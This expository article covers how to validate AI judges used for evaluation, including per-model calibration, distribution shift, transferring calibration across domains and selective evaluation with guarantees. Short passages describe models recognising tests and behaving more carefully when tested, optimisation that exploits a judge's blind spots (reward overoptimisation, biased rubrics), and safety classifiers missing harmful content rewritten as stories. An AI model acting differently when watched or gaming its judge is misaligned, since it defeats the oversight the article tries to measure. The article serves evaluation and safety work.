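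Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Since the exam has an answer key, Fiedler could compare the estimates with the models' true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared calibration used only Qwen's answers to them.

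In biology, Gemma was actually better than Qwen by 4.8 percentage points. The estimates were:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Corrected, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction multiplied that model's apparent lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as judge and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected confidence intervals excluded zero for both judges, so a reader would have had no warning that the ranking was wrong.

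The cause is that the judges' error rates differed between models. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With shared calibration, the corrected difference between two models is the raw difference divided by J, so a raw difference of −12.7 and a J of 0.38 give about −33. The division is meant to restore a true difference that the judge's errors have shrunk, but it enlarges a difference caused by unequal treatment just as much. Some of that unequal treatment may come from the task, because a model can choose the right answer after giving incomplete reasoning, and a judge that sees only the reasoning can reasonably reject it.

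Separate calibration removed the false confidence but was too imprecise to be useful. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with each model's accuracy on the human-labelled answers, then adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers differ from its verdicts on the labelled ones. The adjustment gets little weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ put Gemma ahead with both judges, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. It also requires the labelled and unlabelled answers to have the same base rate. Fiedler's random split of the questions ensured this, but it may not hold for a developer with an old calibration set.

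The problem can occur even when the judge seems to treat both models alike. In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and again both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than a point, with intervals that contained the true value.

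Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference in J. A clear difference is a reason not to share calibration between models, but the mathematics result shows that failing to find one is not enough to justify sharing. The check requires human labels for answers from every model, which removes much of the expected saving in labels. It is worth doing mainly when the same judge will evaluate the same models many times.

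## When the cases in use differ from the cases tested

A random sample describes the set of cases it came from. But a company that tests a judge on messages from the spring will use it on messages from the following winter. By then, the users, the topics and the company's rules may have changed. Researchers call a difference between the test cases and the cases in use a distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

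Suppose a company tests a screening judge on 1,000 messages. In 800 of them the writers speak plainly, and in 200 they use slang or code words. Half the messages of each sort are harmful. On plain messages, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. On coded messages, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.80. After the test, three things could change:

- **The mix of inputs.** Coded messages might grow from 20 to 80 percent of the total, while people would still give the same verdict on any particular message. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
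- **The base rate.** The share of harmful messages might fall from 50 to 5 percent, while the harmful ones still resemble the harmful ones in the test, and the harmless ones the harmless. This is label shift.
- **The human verdict on the same input.** The company might adopt a stricter rule, under which 100 of the 500 messages that used to be harmless now count as harmful. This is concept shift, or conditional shift.

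If the judge flags 8 of those 100 reclassified messages, the scores are:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement rate | Kappa | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 80% coded messages | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 5% harmful messages | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Stricter rule | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 48% |

When coded messages become common, every score falls, although the judge is as good as before on each type of message. When harmful messages become rare, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the agreement rate rises a little, but kappa drops because it depends on the base rate. Someone looking only at kappa could not distinguish these two situations, although the judge makes far more mistakes in the first. Under the stricter rule, the judge gives the same verdicts on the same messages, and its scores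 fall only because people have changed their minds about what is harmful.

Real changes rarely involve only one of these shifts. Harmful messages usually become more common because a new kind has appeared, which changes the mix of inputs as well as the base rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out that hospitals differ in how common diseases are, how staff write records and what local policies apply. A judge that moves from one hospital to another may therefore face all three shifts at once.

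### What reweighting can repair

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the company can correct its scores without new human labels. It measures what share of the new messages are coded, then reweights the test messages to match, as with a stratified sample. A plain message gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a coded message gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. Applying these weights to the original test results gives the scores in the second row of the table.

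The correction makes the estimate less precise because the 200 coded messages now have most of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 messages, it is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308.

If only the base rate has changed, sensitivity and specificity still hold, and the company needs only the new base rate, which it can estimate from the share of new messages that the judge flags, again without new labels. The judge flags 12 percent, so the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section gives the correct base rate, (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.80, or 5 percent.

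But the same correction gives wrong answers if something else has changed. When coded messages become common, the judge flags 42 percent of messages, and the formula estimates a base rate of 42.5 percent, although 50 percent of messages are still harmful. Under the stricter rule, the formula estimates 50 percent, but the true rate is now 60 percent. The company has to know which kind of shift it faces before it can choose a correction, and it can't tell from the flags alone.

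When the human verdict changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and reweighting them can't fix that. The company needs new verdicts from people. It can collect them on the old messages, which haven't changed, and if it knows which messages the new rule affects, it can relabel only those.

Human verdicts can also change when different people do the judging, even if the policy stays the same. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently rated the same 50 items and agreed on 37, with a kappa of 0.47. The paper's author agreed with one of the two on 47 items, with a kappa of 0.88. The sample is small (the 95 percent interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.24 to 0.68), but if a hospital replaced one of these clinicians with the other, its AI judge's agreement score could immediately drop sharply.

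The same experts' verdicts can produce different agreement rates depending on how they are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent. The review also warns that a judge may keep applying old medical standards after new evidence and treatments have changed them.

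### Why unlabelled cases cannot guarantee calibration

Some AI judges give a probability that an answer is correct, such as 0.8, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. These scores are calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Models are often overconfident, so developers fit an adjustment on labelled answers, which might turn every 0.95 into 0.7. An adjustment that works for mathematics answers may fail for summaries.

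Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that nobody can rule out such a failure from unlabelled new cases without assuming something about how the new cases relate to the old ones. In their proof, all the new answers look alike and get the same raw score, and either 25 percent or 75 percent of them are correct. A method that uses only the old labelled answers and the new unlabelled ones has the same data in both situations, so it must produce the same adjusted score, q. Its error is the distance from q to 0.25 in one situation and to 0.75 in the other. These distances add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.5 makes the error exactly 0.25 in both situations, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case error.

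Adjustments can sometimes work in a new domain. Afrin and Shihab also prove that exact reweighting gives the right answer if answers of any given sort are correct as often as before and every sort of new answer also occurs among the old ones. But unlabelled cases can't confirm the first condition. In the screening example, the stricter rule left the messages and the judge's flags unchanged, so a company that monitored only those would have noticed nothing.

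A developer might instead label a few new answers and check whether the share of correct answers has changed. Afrin and Shihab call the size of this change the accuracy gap. "Accuracy" here refers to the model that wrote the answers, so the accuracy gap is a change in the base rate. A large gap can be a warning, because the calibration error is always at least as large as the distance between the average adjusted score and the share of correct answers. If that share falls from 70 to 50 percent while the average score stays at 0.70, the error is at least 0.20.

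However, an accuracy gap of zero does not show that a judge's scores are still calibrated in the new domain. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In the old domain, 25 percent of the low-scoring answers and 75 percent of the high-scoring answers are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the new domain, the percentages are reversed. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the accuracy gap is zero, but each score in the new domain differs by 0.5 from the share of answers with that score that are correct.

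### What happened in 1,176 transfers

To find out how often adjustments fail in practice, Afrin and Shihab collected 40 questions from each of eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered every question, and 13 judges scored each answer between 0 and 1. Eight of the judges were open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four were somewhat larger open models, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

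A transfer means fitting an adjustment for one judge in one domain and using it in another. With eight domains, there are 56 possible transfers per judge, or 728 for all 13 judges. The eight smaller judges also scored answers by a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, which added 448 transfers for a total of 1,176.

The main results come from the 448 transfers with the eight smaller judges and Qwen's answers. The accuracy gap was a poor predictor of whether an adjustment would fail. Its correlation with the change in error after the adjustment was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On Llama's answers the correlation was 0.09. The gap would have looked more useful if the researchers had naively used the same answers to compute it and to measure the error, because the correlation on Qwen's answers would then have been 0.44.

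The two main adjustments were temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling has one setting, which makes all scores more or less extreme. Platt scaling has two, so it can also shift all scores up or down. Afrin and Shihab measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the adjusted scores were worse than the raw ones.

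| Adjustment | Labelled answers used | Change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from each of the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

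In Afrin and Shihab's tests, using 16 labels from the new domain instead of an adjustment from the old domain cut the harm rate of Platt scaling from 0.34 to 0.12. The harm rate of temperature scaling fell only from 0.13 to 0.09, a difference well within the margin of error. Afrin and Shihab highlight the drop from 0.34 to 0.09, which compares Platt scaling without the new labels to temperature scaling with them. A developer without new labels could have avoided most of the harm by choosing temperature scaling, the simpler method.

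Even the best adjustment left the scores barely better than giving every answer 0.5, which would have resulted in a Brier score of 0.25. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, and the adjustment in the last row of the table lowers it to about 0.243. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making overconfident scores less extreme. These judges also ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 61 percent of the time, and temperature scaling can't improve a ranking.

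Reusing an adjustment from the old domain hurt better judges more. For the four larger open models, Platt scaling from the old domain made the scores worse in 55 percent of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling from the old domain raised its error by 0.052, while 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount and did not raise it in any of the 56 transfers. Because this result comes from a single judge, it only suggests that strong judges need labels from the new domain even more than weak ones do.

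Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the accuracy gap as a formal test, rejecting an adjustment when the gap implied that its error must be too large. The test never rejected a good adjustment, but it needed an enormous number of labels to detect bad ones. With 16 labels it rejected nothing, and with 1,024 it caught only 13 percent of the bad adjustments. It was clearly better to use the 16 labels to make a new adjustment.

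### Reweighting on simulated and real shifts

The same study tested reweighting on simulated shifts, where the researchers knew what had changed. The figures are average Brier scores, so lower is better:

| What changed | No correction | Correction estimated without new labels | Correction using the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Base rate | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
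| Correct verdict on the same input | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real move between domains | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Reweighting corrected almost perfectly for a change in the mix of inputs, though the researchers had designed that simulation so that any working method would help. It corrected only partly for a change in the base rate, and not at all for a change in the correct verdicts.

Reweighting also did not help with real moves between domains. The researchers computed the weights by training a classifier to tell the old domain's questions from the new one's by their wording, and it typically separated them perfectly. Mathematics questions and requests for summaries share so little vocabulary that no old question could represent a new one. The weights were almost equal, so the reweighted adjustment was the same as the ordinary one. Compared with making no correction, assuming that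 only the base rate had changed raised the average error by 0.023 and did harm in 49 percent of transfers.

Reweighting is therefore reasonable when a company's messages gradually shift from one familiar topic to another, but not when the company starts using its judge for a new task.

The study has important limits. Each transfer's result is based on 24 answers, and the transfers overlap heavily because they reuse the same judges and the same eight domains. Nearly all the judges and both models that wrote the answers were small. The study used no human labels. Fixed rules decided whether an answer was correct, for instance by running code or comparing numbers, except that a small language model decided for about two thirds of the summaries. These limits don't affect the proofs, but the harm rates could be quite different for a leading judge that people had checked on hundreds of cases.

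### Altered medical concepts

Other studies measured agreement with people directly, before and after changing the cases. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients to evaluate an AI aid for choosing antidepressants. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, one of the framework's judges, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

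The review gives neither the agreement rates nor the base rates for the two sets, so some of the fall in kappa could be a base-rate effect, but only an extreme change in base rates would explain all of it. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.89 has a kappa of 0.78 on a balanced set, which would drop to 0.24 only if one category shrank to about 2 percent of the cases. More likely, the judge made more mistakes on the altered concepts, as models did on the reworded moral scenarios.

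### The same content in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, came close to changing only the mix of inputs. They took 100 chatbot responses, half of which a majority of three people had judged harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals on at least 99 percent of the rewritten responses in every style, so the base rate and the human verdicts stayed essentially the same while the style changed.

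Four open models built to detect harmful content then judged every version. Stories caused the most trouble:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | Agreement, original | Agreement, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
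| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Bulleted lists, by contrast, raised every judge's agreement by one or two points. With 50 harmful responses, a difference of one or two means little, but HarmBench's 12 extra misses and ShieldGemma's 10 are hard to attribute to chance.

The agreement rate hides part of the problem. Three of the four judges became more lenient towards stories, whether harmful or harmless, so they missed more harmful responses but also raised fewer false alarms. HarmBench's specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.86. If only 1 percent of responses were harmful, as might be the case in ordinary use, its agreement rate would rise from 78 to 86 percent when the responses became stories. A company that monitored only agreement would conclude that its judge had improved, although the judge would be missing three times as many harmful responses.

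These judges are from 2024, and newer ones may handle stories better. The method is still useful because restyling a labelled set takes little work and people only need to confirm that the labels still apply.

### Differences between language communities

A judge can also do well in one language and badly in another. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles that native speakers wrote for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. In one German riddle, the solver must name "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November.

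Native speakers and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28 model configurations' answers to the riddles. On 25,370 answers from 57 communities, each judge had a kappa of 0.83 or 0.84 with the native speakers on whether an answer was correct. On a smaller set labelled by two native speakers, the judges agreed with the speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other, at around 0.80.

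Agreement varied widely between the languages in those averages. Kappa was 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan but 0.65 for Swahili, for which the researchers recommend extra checks by native speakers. Someone who read only the overall figure would overestimate the judges' agreement in Swahili and underestimate it in Belarusian.

One likely cause is that the judges relied heavily on the reference answer. They wrongly rejected about 5 percent of the answers that native speakers had marked simply as correct, but 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the reference. Agreement would therefore be lower for a community where many riddles have several good answers, even if the judges understood its language well.

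Base rates probably contribute too. Models answered 4 to 14 percent of riddles correctly in the eight hardest communities, which include Swahili, and 47 to 66 percent in the eight easiest. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 has a kappa of 0.90 when half the answers are correct, but 0.76 when a tenth are. Agreement between people also varied, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, so a low kappa in one community may not be due to the judge. Sensitivity and specificity for each community would show how much of the range comes from the judges.

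### Selecting answers that the judge likes

The changes in cases described so far had nothing to do with the judge. But developers also use AI judges to choose between answers and train models, which changes the cases in a way that exposes the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot cites an invented source in 1 percent of its answers. A person would reject those answers, but the judge gives them its highest marks. On all other answers, the judge and the person agree. On a random sample the agreement rate is 99 percent, and there is a 5 percent chance that a test of 300 answers would contain no invented source at all. Now suppose the developer has the chatbot write several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest mark. An invented source wins whenever at least one of the answers contains one:

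| Answers written per question | Chosen answers with an invented source | Agreement on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% |

Neither the judge's standards nor the person's change from row to row. Selecting the answers that the judge rates highest turns a rare mistake into the usual case, because it favors answers the judge overrates. Underrating an answer does much less damage, since that answer isn't chosen.

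Real judges are unlikely to have such a clear-cut blind spot. If a judge's errors were random and moderate in size, selection would still favor answers the judge overrates, but those answers would also be better than average. Selection is dangerous when the errors are large and a model can reproduce them.

Training a model to get high scores works in a similar way, except that the model learns to produce the overrated answers more often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one scoring model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. As they optimised a chatbot to score highly on one of the smaller models, that model's scores kept rising, while the original model's scores rose at first and then fell.

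Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a judge's written instructions can also preserve agreement on a benchmark while lowering it on other cases. They found that models trained on the resulting verdicts absorb the bias.

A developer who uses an AI judge to select answers or train a model should measure the judge's agreement with humans on the answers that result, because a sample taken beforehand contains too few of them.

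### Answers from newer models

Developers usually test a judge on answers from current models and then use it on answers from later ones. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4-mini judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.37 percent of 3,864 items, with a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points. All the items came from sessions with one model, GLM-5, and the paper cautions that the result doesn't validate the judge for every model's output. The margin of error applies only to agreement on GLM-5's answers, and agreement on another model's answers could fall well outside it. In Fiedler's tests, for example, Mistral Large judged Gemma's correct answers much more harshly than Qwen's.

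Stronger models may be harder to judge, since their mistakes tend to be more plausible. On the riddles, the two judges were most lenient towards the strongest models. Among the answers that native speakers had rejected, 9.0 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 6.9 percent of GPT-5.5's were accepted by both judges. This has little effect on those models' scores, because they make few mistakes. Gemini answered 79.4 percent of the riddles correctly, so wrongly accepting 9 percent of the rest would add less than 2 points. The leniency matters more to someone who uses a judge to find the remaining mistakes.

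Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to limit the work of checking each new model. Simple rules first score exact matches and empty answers. Existing human labels then cover any answer that an earlier model gave to the same riddle. The two judges score the rest, and native speakers check the answers on which the judges disagree. When the researchers treated each of their models as new, the rules and existing labels covered about 80 percent of the leading models' answers, and native speakers would have needed to check only 100 to 115 answers per leading model.

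This works well for riddles, because the answers are short and strong models often give the same ones. For the smallest models, whose wrong answers were mostly unique, rules and existing labels covered only 2 to 13 percent. Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so a developer who judges essays or medical advice would need new labels for each new model.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail to represent ordinary use if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Models sometimes show signs of detecting this.

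If a model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, the test answers that people and the judge label will contain fewer violations, and perhaps different ones. A lower base rate alone would be easy to correct for. But if the kinds of violation that occur in ordinary use never appear in tests, the judge's sensitivity to them is unknown, and reweighting the test data can't reveal it. Labelling a random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, as long as nothing indicates to the model that anyone will review them.

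## Delegating only the cases on which agreement can be bounded

A company can let an AI judge's verdict stand when the judge is confident and send the other cases to a person. The share of cases that the judge decides is its coverage. A judge that agrees with people on 80 percent of all cases might agree with them on 95 percent of the half where it is most confident.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) turned this idea into selective evaluation, a method for AI judges that comes with a statistical guarantee. The method uses human-labelled cases to find how confident the judge must be before the company can rely on it.

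### The threshold algorithm

The company first chooses the disagreement rate it will tolerate, say 10 percent, and the chance it will accept of picking a bad threshold, also 10 percent. It then has people label a random sample of cases as a calibration set. The AI judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the judge has a confidence of at least 0.90 on 200 of these cases and disagrees with people on 8 of them, or 4 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the company may have drawn a lucky sample. The exact binomial upper bound is the rate R at which 8 or fewer disagreements would occur only 10 percent of the time:

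P(Bin(200, R) ≤ 8) = 0.10,

where Bin(200, R) is the number of disagreements in 200 independent cases that each have a chance R of disagreement. The solution is 6.4 percent. The threshold of 0.90 therefore passes if the company tolerates 10 percent disagreement and fails if it tolerates 5 percent, although the observed rate is below 5.

The company starts with a high threshold, lowers it in steps that it fixed beforehand, and stops before the bound exceeds the tolerance. With 500 calibration cases, the results might look like this:

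| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 280 | 17 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 28 | 8.2% | 10.5% |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the company would choose 0.85, and the judge would decide 56 percent of cases. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the company would choose 0.95, and the judge would decide 20 percent.

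Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure limits the chance that a company accepts a bad threshold by luck. If it instead computed the bound at a hundred thresholds and kept the lowest one that passed, it would have many chances to make that mistake. With the fixed order, the company can end up with a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above 10 percent only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent.

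Even with no disagreements, it takes 22 cases to bring the bound on the disagreement rate below 10 percent and 45 to bring it below 5 percent. If a company starts at a threshold that only a dozen cases reach, it will fail the first test and delegate nothing.

### Three judges in a row

Jung and colleagues saved money by using three judges in sequence. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judged every case first. GPT-3.5 judged the cases on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 judged those on which GPT-3.5 was not. The researchers calibrated each judge on the cases the previous ones had left, and divided the 10 percent chance of a bad threshold equally among the three. If GPT-4 was not confident enough either, the case received no verdict, and in practice a person could decide it.

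They tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement with the majority of human annotators. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 calibration cases:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
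| Three judges, threshold based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method picked the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement was under 10 percent, and it missed the target about half the time. The full method met the target about as often as it was designed to, and its coverage was only 2 points lower. GPT-4 made fewer than half of the accepted verdicts. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85 percent, Jung and colleagues reached 63.2 percent coverage and met the target in 91.0 percent of runs.

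### Confidence from simulated annotators

Coverage depends on how well the confidence scores separate cases where people would agree with the judge from cases where they would not. Models tend to be overconfident, both when they state their confidence in words and when researchers infer it from the probability the model assigns to its chosen verdict.

Jung and colleagues instead had the model imitate five annotators in turn. For each one, they showed it five examples of that annotator's choices and asked it to predict the annotator's verdict on the new case. They then averaged the five probabilities. If the model gives answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, it chooses A with a confidence of 0.80.

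For GPT-4 on a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. Imitating real people accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the gap rose only to 0.113, so about 85 percent of the improvement remained. On the summaries, about 75 percent remained. Most of the improvement apparently came from averaging over several different prompts.

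The extra prompts also added little coverage. On Chatbot Arena, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage from 60.9 to 63.2 percent and more than quadrupled the cost.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration cases are a random sample, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the judge will disagree with people on no more than 10 percent of the cases it accepts from the same population. The 90 percent reflects the chance involved in drawing the calibration set. The 10 percent limit applies to the average over all accepted cases, not to any one case or kind of case.

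In the example with 500 cases, the judge disagreed with people on 9 of the 80 cases (11 percent) with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.90, which is more than the company tolerates. Larger failures can also go unnoticed. If 5 percent of the accepted cases were in Swahili and the judge disagreed with people on 60 percent of those, they would add only 3 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate. A company that needs a guarantee for Swahili has to calibrate on Swahili cases.

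The guarantee is also almost useless for finding rare cases. If 5 of 500 calibration messages are harmful, a judge that confidently passes all 500 misses every harmful one. The upper bound on its disagreement rate is still only 1.8 percent, so it meets a tolerance of 5 percent at full coverage.

The cases that AI judges decline and leave to people are harder than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 Chatbot Arena cases. On average, 90.2 percent of annotators sided with the majority on the cases the judges accepted, compared with 81.5 percent on the cases they declined. Although people and models often find different cases hard, the judges' confidence partly tracked human disagreement. Human-human agreement on all cases is therefore too low a benchmark for the accepted ones.

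Once the system is running, people label only the cases the judge declines, so nobody would notice if it began to fail on the cases it accepts. This is verification bias again, and the remedy is to have people check a random sample of accepted cases.

### The price of a lower tolerance

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured how coverage changes with the tolerated disagreement rate. Their confidence scores come from judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. On MT-Bench, two of their judges had these coverages:

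| Tolerated disagreement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 15% | 56% | 79% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 25% | 99% | 100% |

Coverage, like agreement, depends on the test cases. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the Llama judge decided 54 percent of cases on MT-Bench but 94 percent on RewardBench. The researchers left out every case that people called a tie, so these figures don't show what share the judge would decide if ties were included.

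*SCOPE* uses a more permissive rule than the exact bound. A threshold passes if

disagreements − tolerance × accepted cases ≤ −1.

With a tolerance of 10 percent, each disagreement uses up the budget added by nine agreements. In the 500-case example, the 0.80 threshold gives 28 − 34 = −6, so it passes, although it failed the exact bound. Coverage would rise from 56 to at least 68 percent.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. In the experiments, average disagreement was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, just under the tolerance, so disagreement probably exceeded the tolerance in many individual runs. The guarantee of Jung and colleagues is more useful to a company that calibrates once and then relies on the result for a year.

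Sometimes a judge is unsure because it lacks information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges that were unsure whether an answer was correct searched the web and tried again. They declined only if they were still unsure. On one set of factual questions, with a tolerance of 20 percent, searching raised the share of cases a small judge decided from 7 to 82 percent. But with a tolerance of 5 percent, no judge decided more than 21 percent of cases on any of the four sets. The reference verdicts came mainly from another model that had seen the right answers, not from people.

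The exact bound in that study applies to a pair of thresholds, one for each attempt, that the company chose beforehand. The researchers instead searched many pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage, which weakens the guarantee. They also report a stricter bound that corrects for the search.

Raising the threshold doesn't always improve agreement. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of AI judges predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Kappa with the actual results rose from 0.14 at full coverage to 0.29 at 49 percent coverage, but was 0.27 when only unanimous verdicts counted, which reduced coverage to 25 percent. The confidence intervals are wide, and the analysis was exploratory.

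### When confidence does not track agreement

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated Jung's procedure with newer judges and a target of 85 percent agreement in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. With simulated annotators, the procedure met the target in 37 to 91 percent of runs, depending on the dataset and the judges. They attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with agreement, so they trained a small neural network to produce better ones. Its scores raised the success rate in every setting, but only to 43 to 52 percent on the hardest dataset.

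This diagnosis is probably incomplete. Poor confidence scores should lower coverage, because the algorithm will stop early, but they shouldn't break the guarantee. Stopping at the first failure is valid for any sequence of thresholds fixed in advance, whether or not agreement rises with confidence. Bad luck in the test cases can explain some missed targets, but not why, with another confidence measure, the judges accepted 59 percent of cases on the hardest dataset and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. If the calibration and test cases were random draws from the same data, thresholds that bad would rarely have passed. A difference between the two sets of cases, or between the code and the published algorithm, seems a more likely explanation.

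Confidence becomes less informative when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared agreement at different confidence thresholds. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among five summaries, agreement was lower at the higher threshold in 14 percent of comparisons. With 20 summaries, this rose to 34 percent, closer to the 50 percent expected if confidence were unrelated to agreement.

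In their solution, the judge first draws up a shortlist that has, say, a 90 percent chance of containing the human favourite. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if it is confident enough. When the favourite is on the shortlist, these picks are guaranteed to match it at least 90 percent of the time. Together, the two steps give at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, agreement on the cases where the judge picks an answer. This combined guarantee assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to lack the favourite when the judge is confident than when it is not. Li and colleagues found this to be approximately true in their data, but they can't prove it for other data.

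### Guarantees when the cases change

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested the method when this assumption fails by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. With a target of 85 percent, coverage was 55 percent instead of 63, and the method still met the target in 91 percent of runs. This is encouraging, but the change was mild because both groups of answers came from the same website and the researchers had divided the chatbots at random.

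A change in the base rate alone can invalidate a threshold. Lee and colleagues point out that the chance that a particular verdict is right depends on the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For the screening judge from earlier sections, 90 percent of flags are correct when half the messages are harmful, but only 50 percent are when a tenth are harmful. A company that tested the judge on a balanced set and then delegated only the flags would expect far fewer errors than it would get if a tenth of its messages were harmful.

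Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, offer a guarantee for a changing mix of cases. Their judge returns "correct", "incorrect" or both labels, and returning both amounts to declining. The method promises that the returned set will contain the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent, minus a small allowance for error. It rests on these assumptions:

- The company sorts its cases into groups that it fixes beforehand.
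- Every group among the new cases also occurs among the old ones.
- Within each group, the cases and the right verdicts on them are the same as before.

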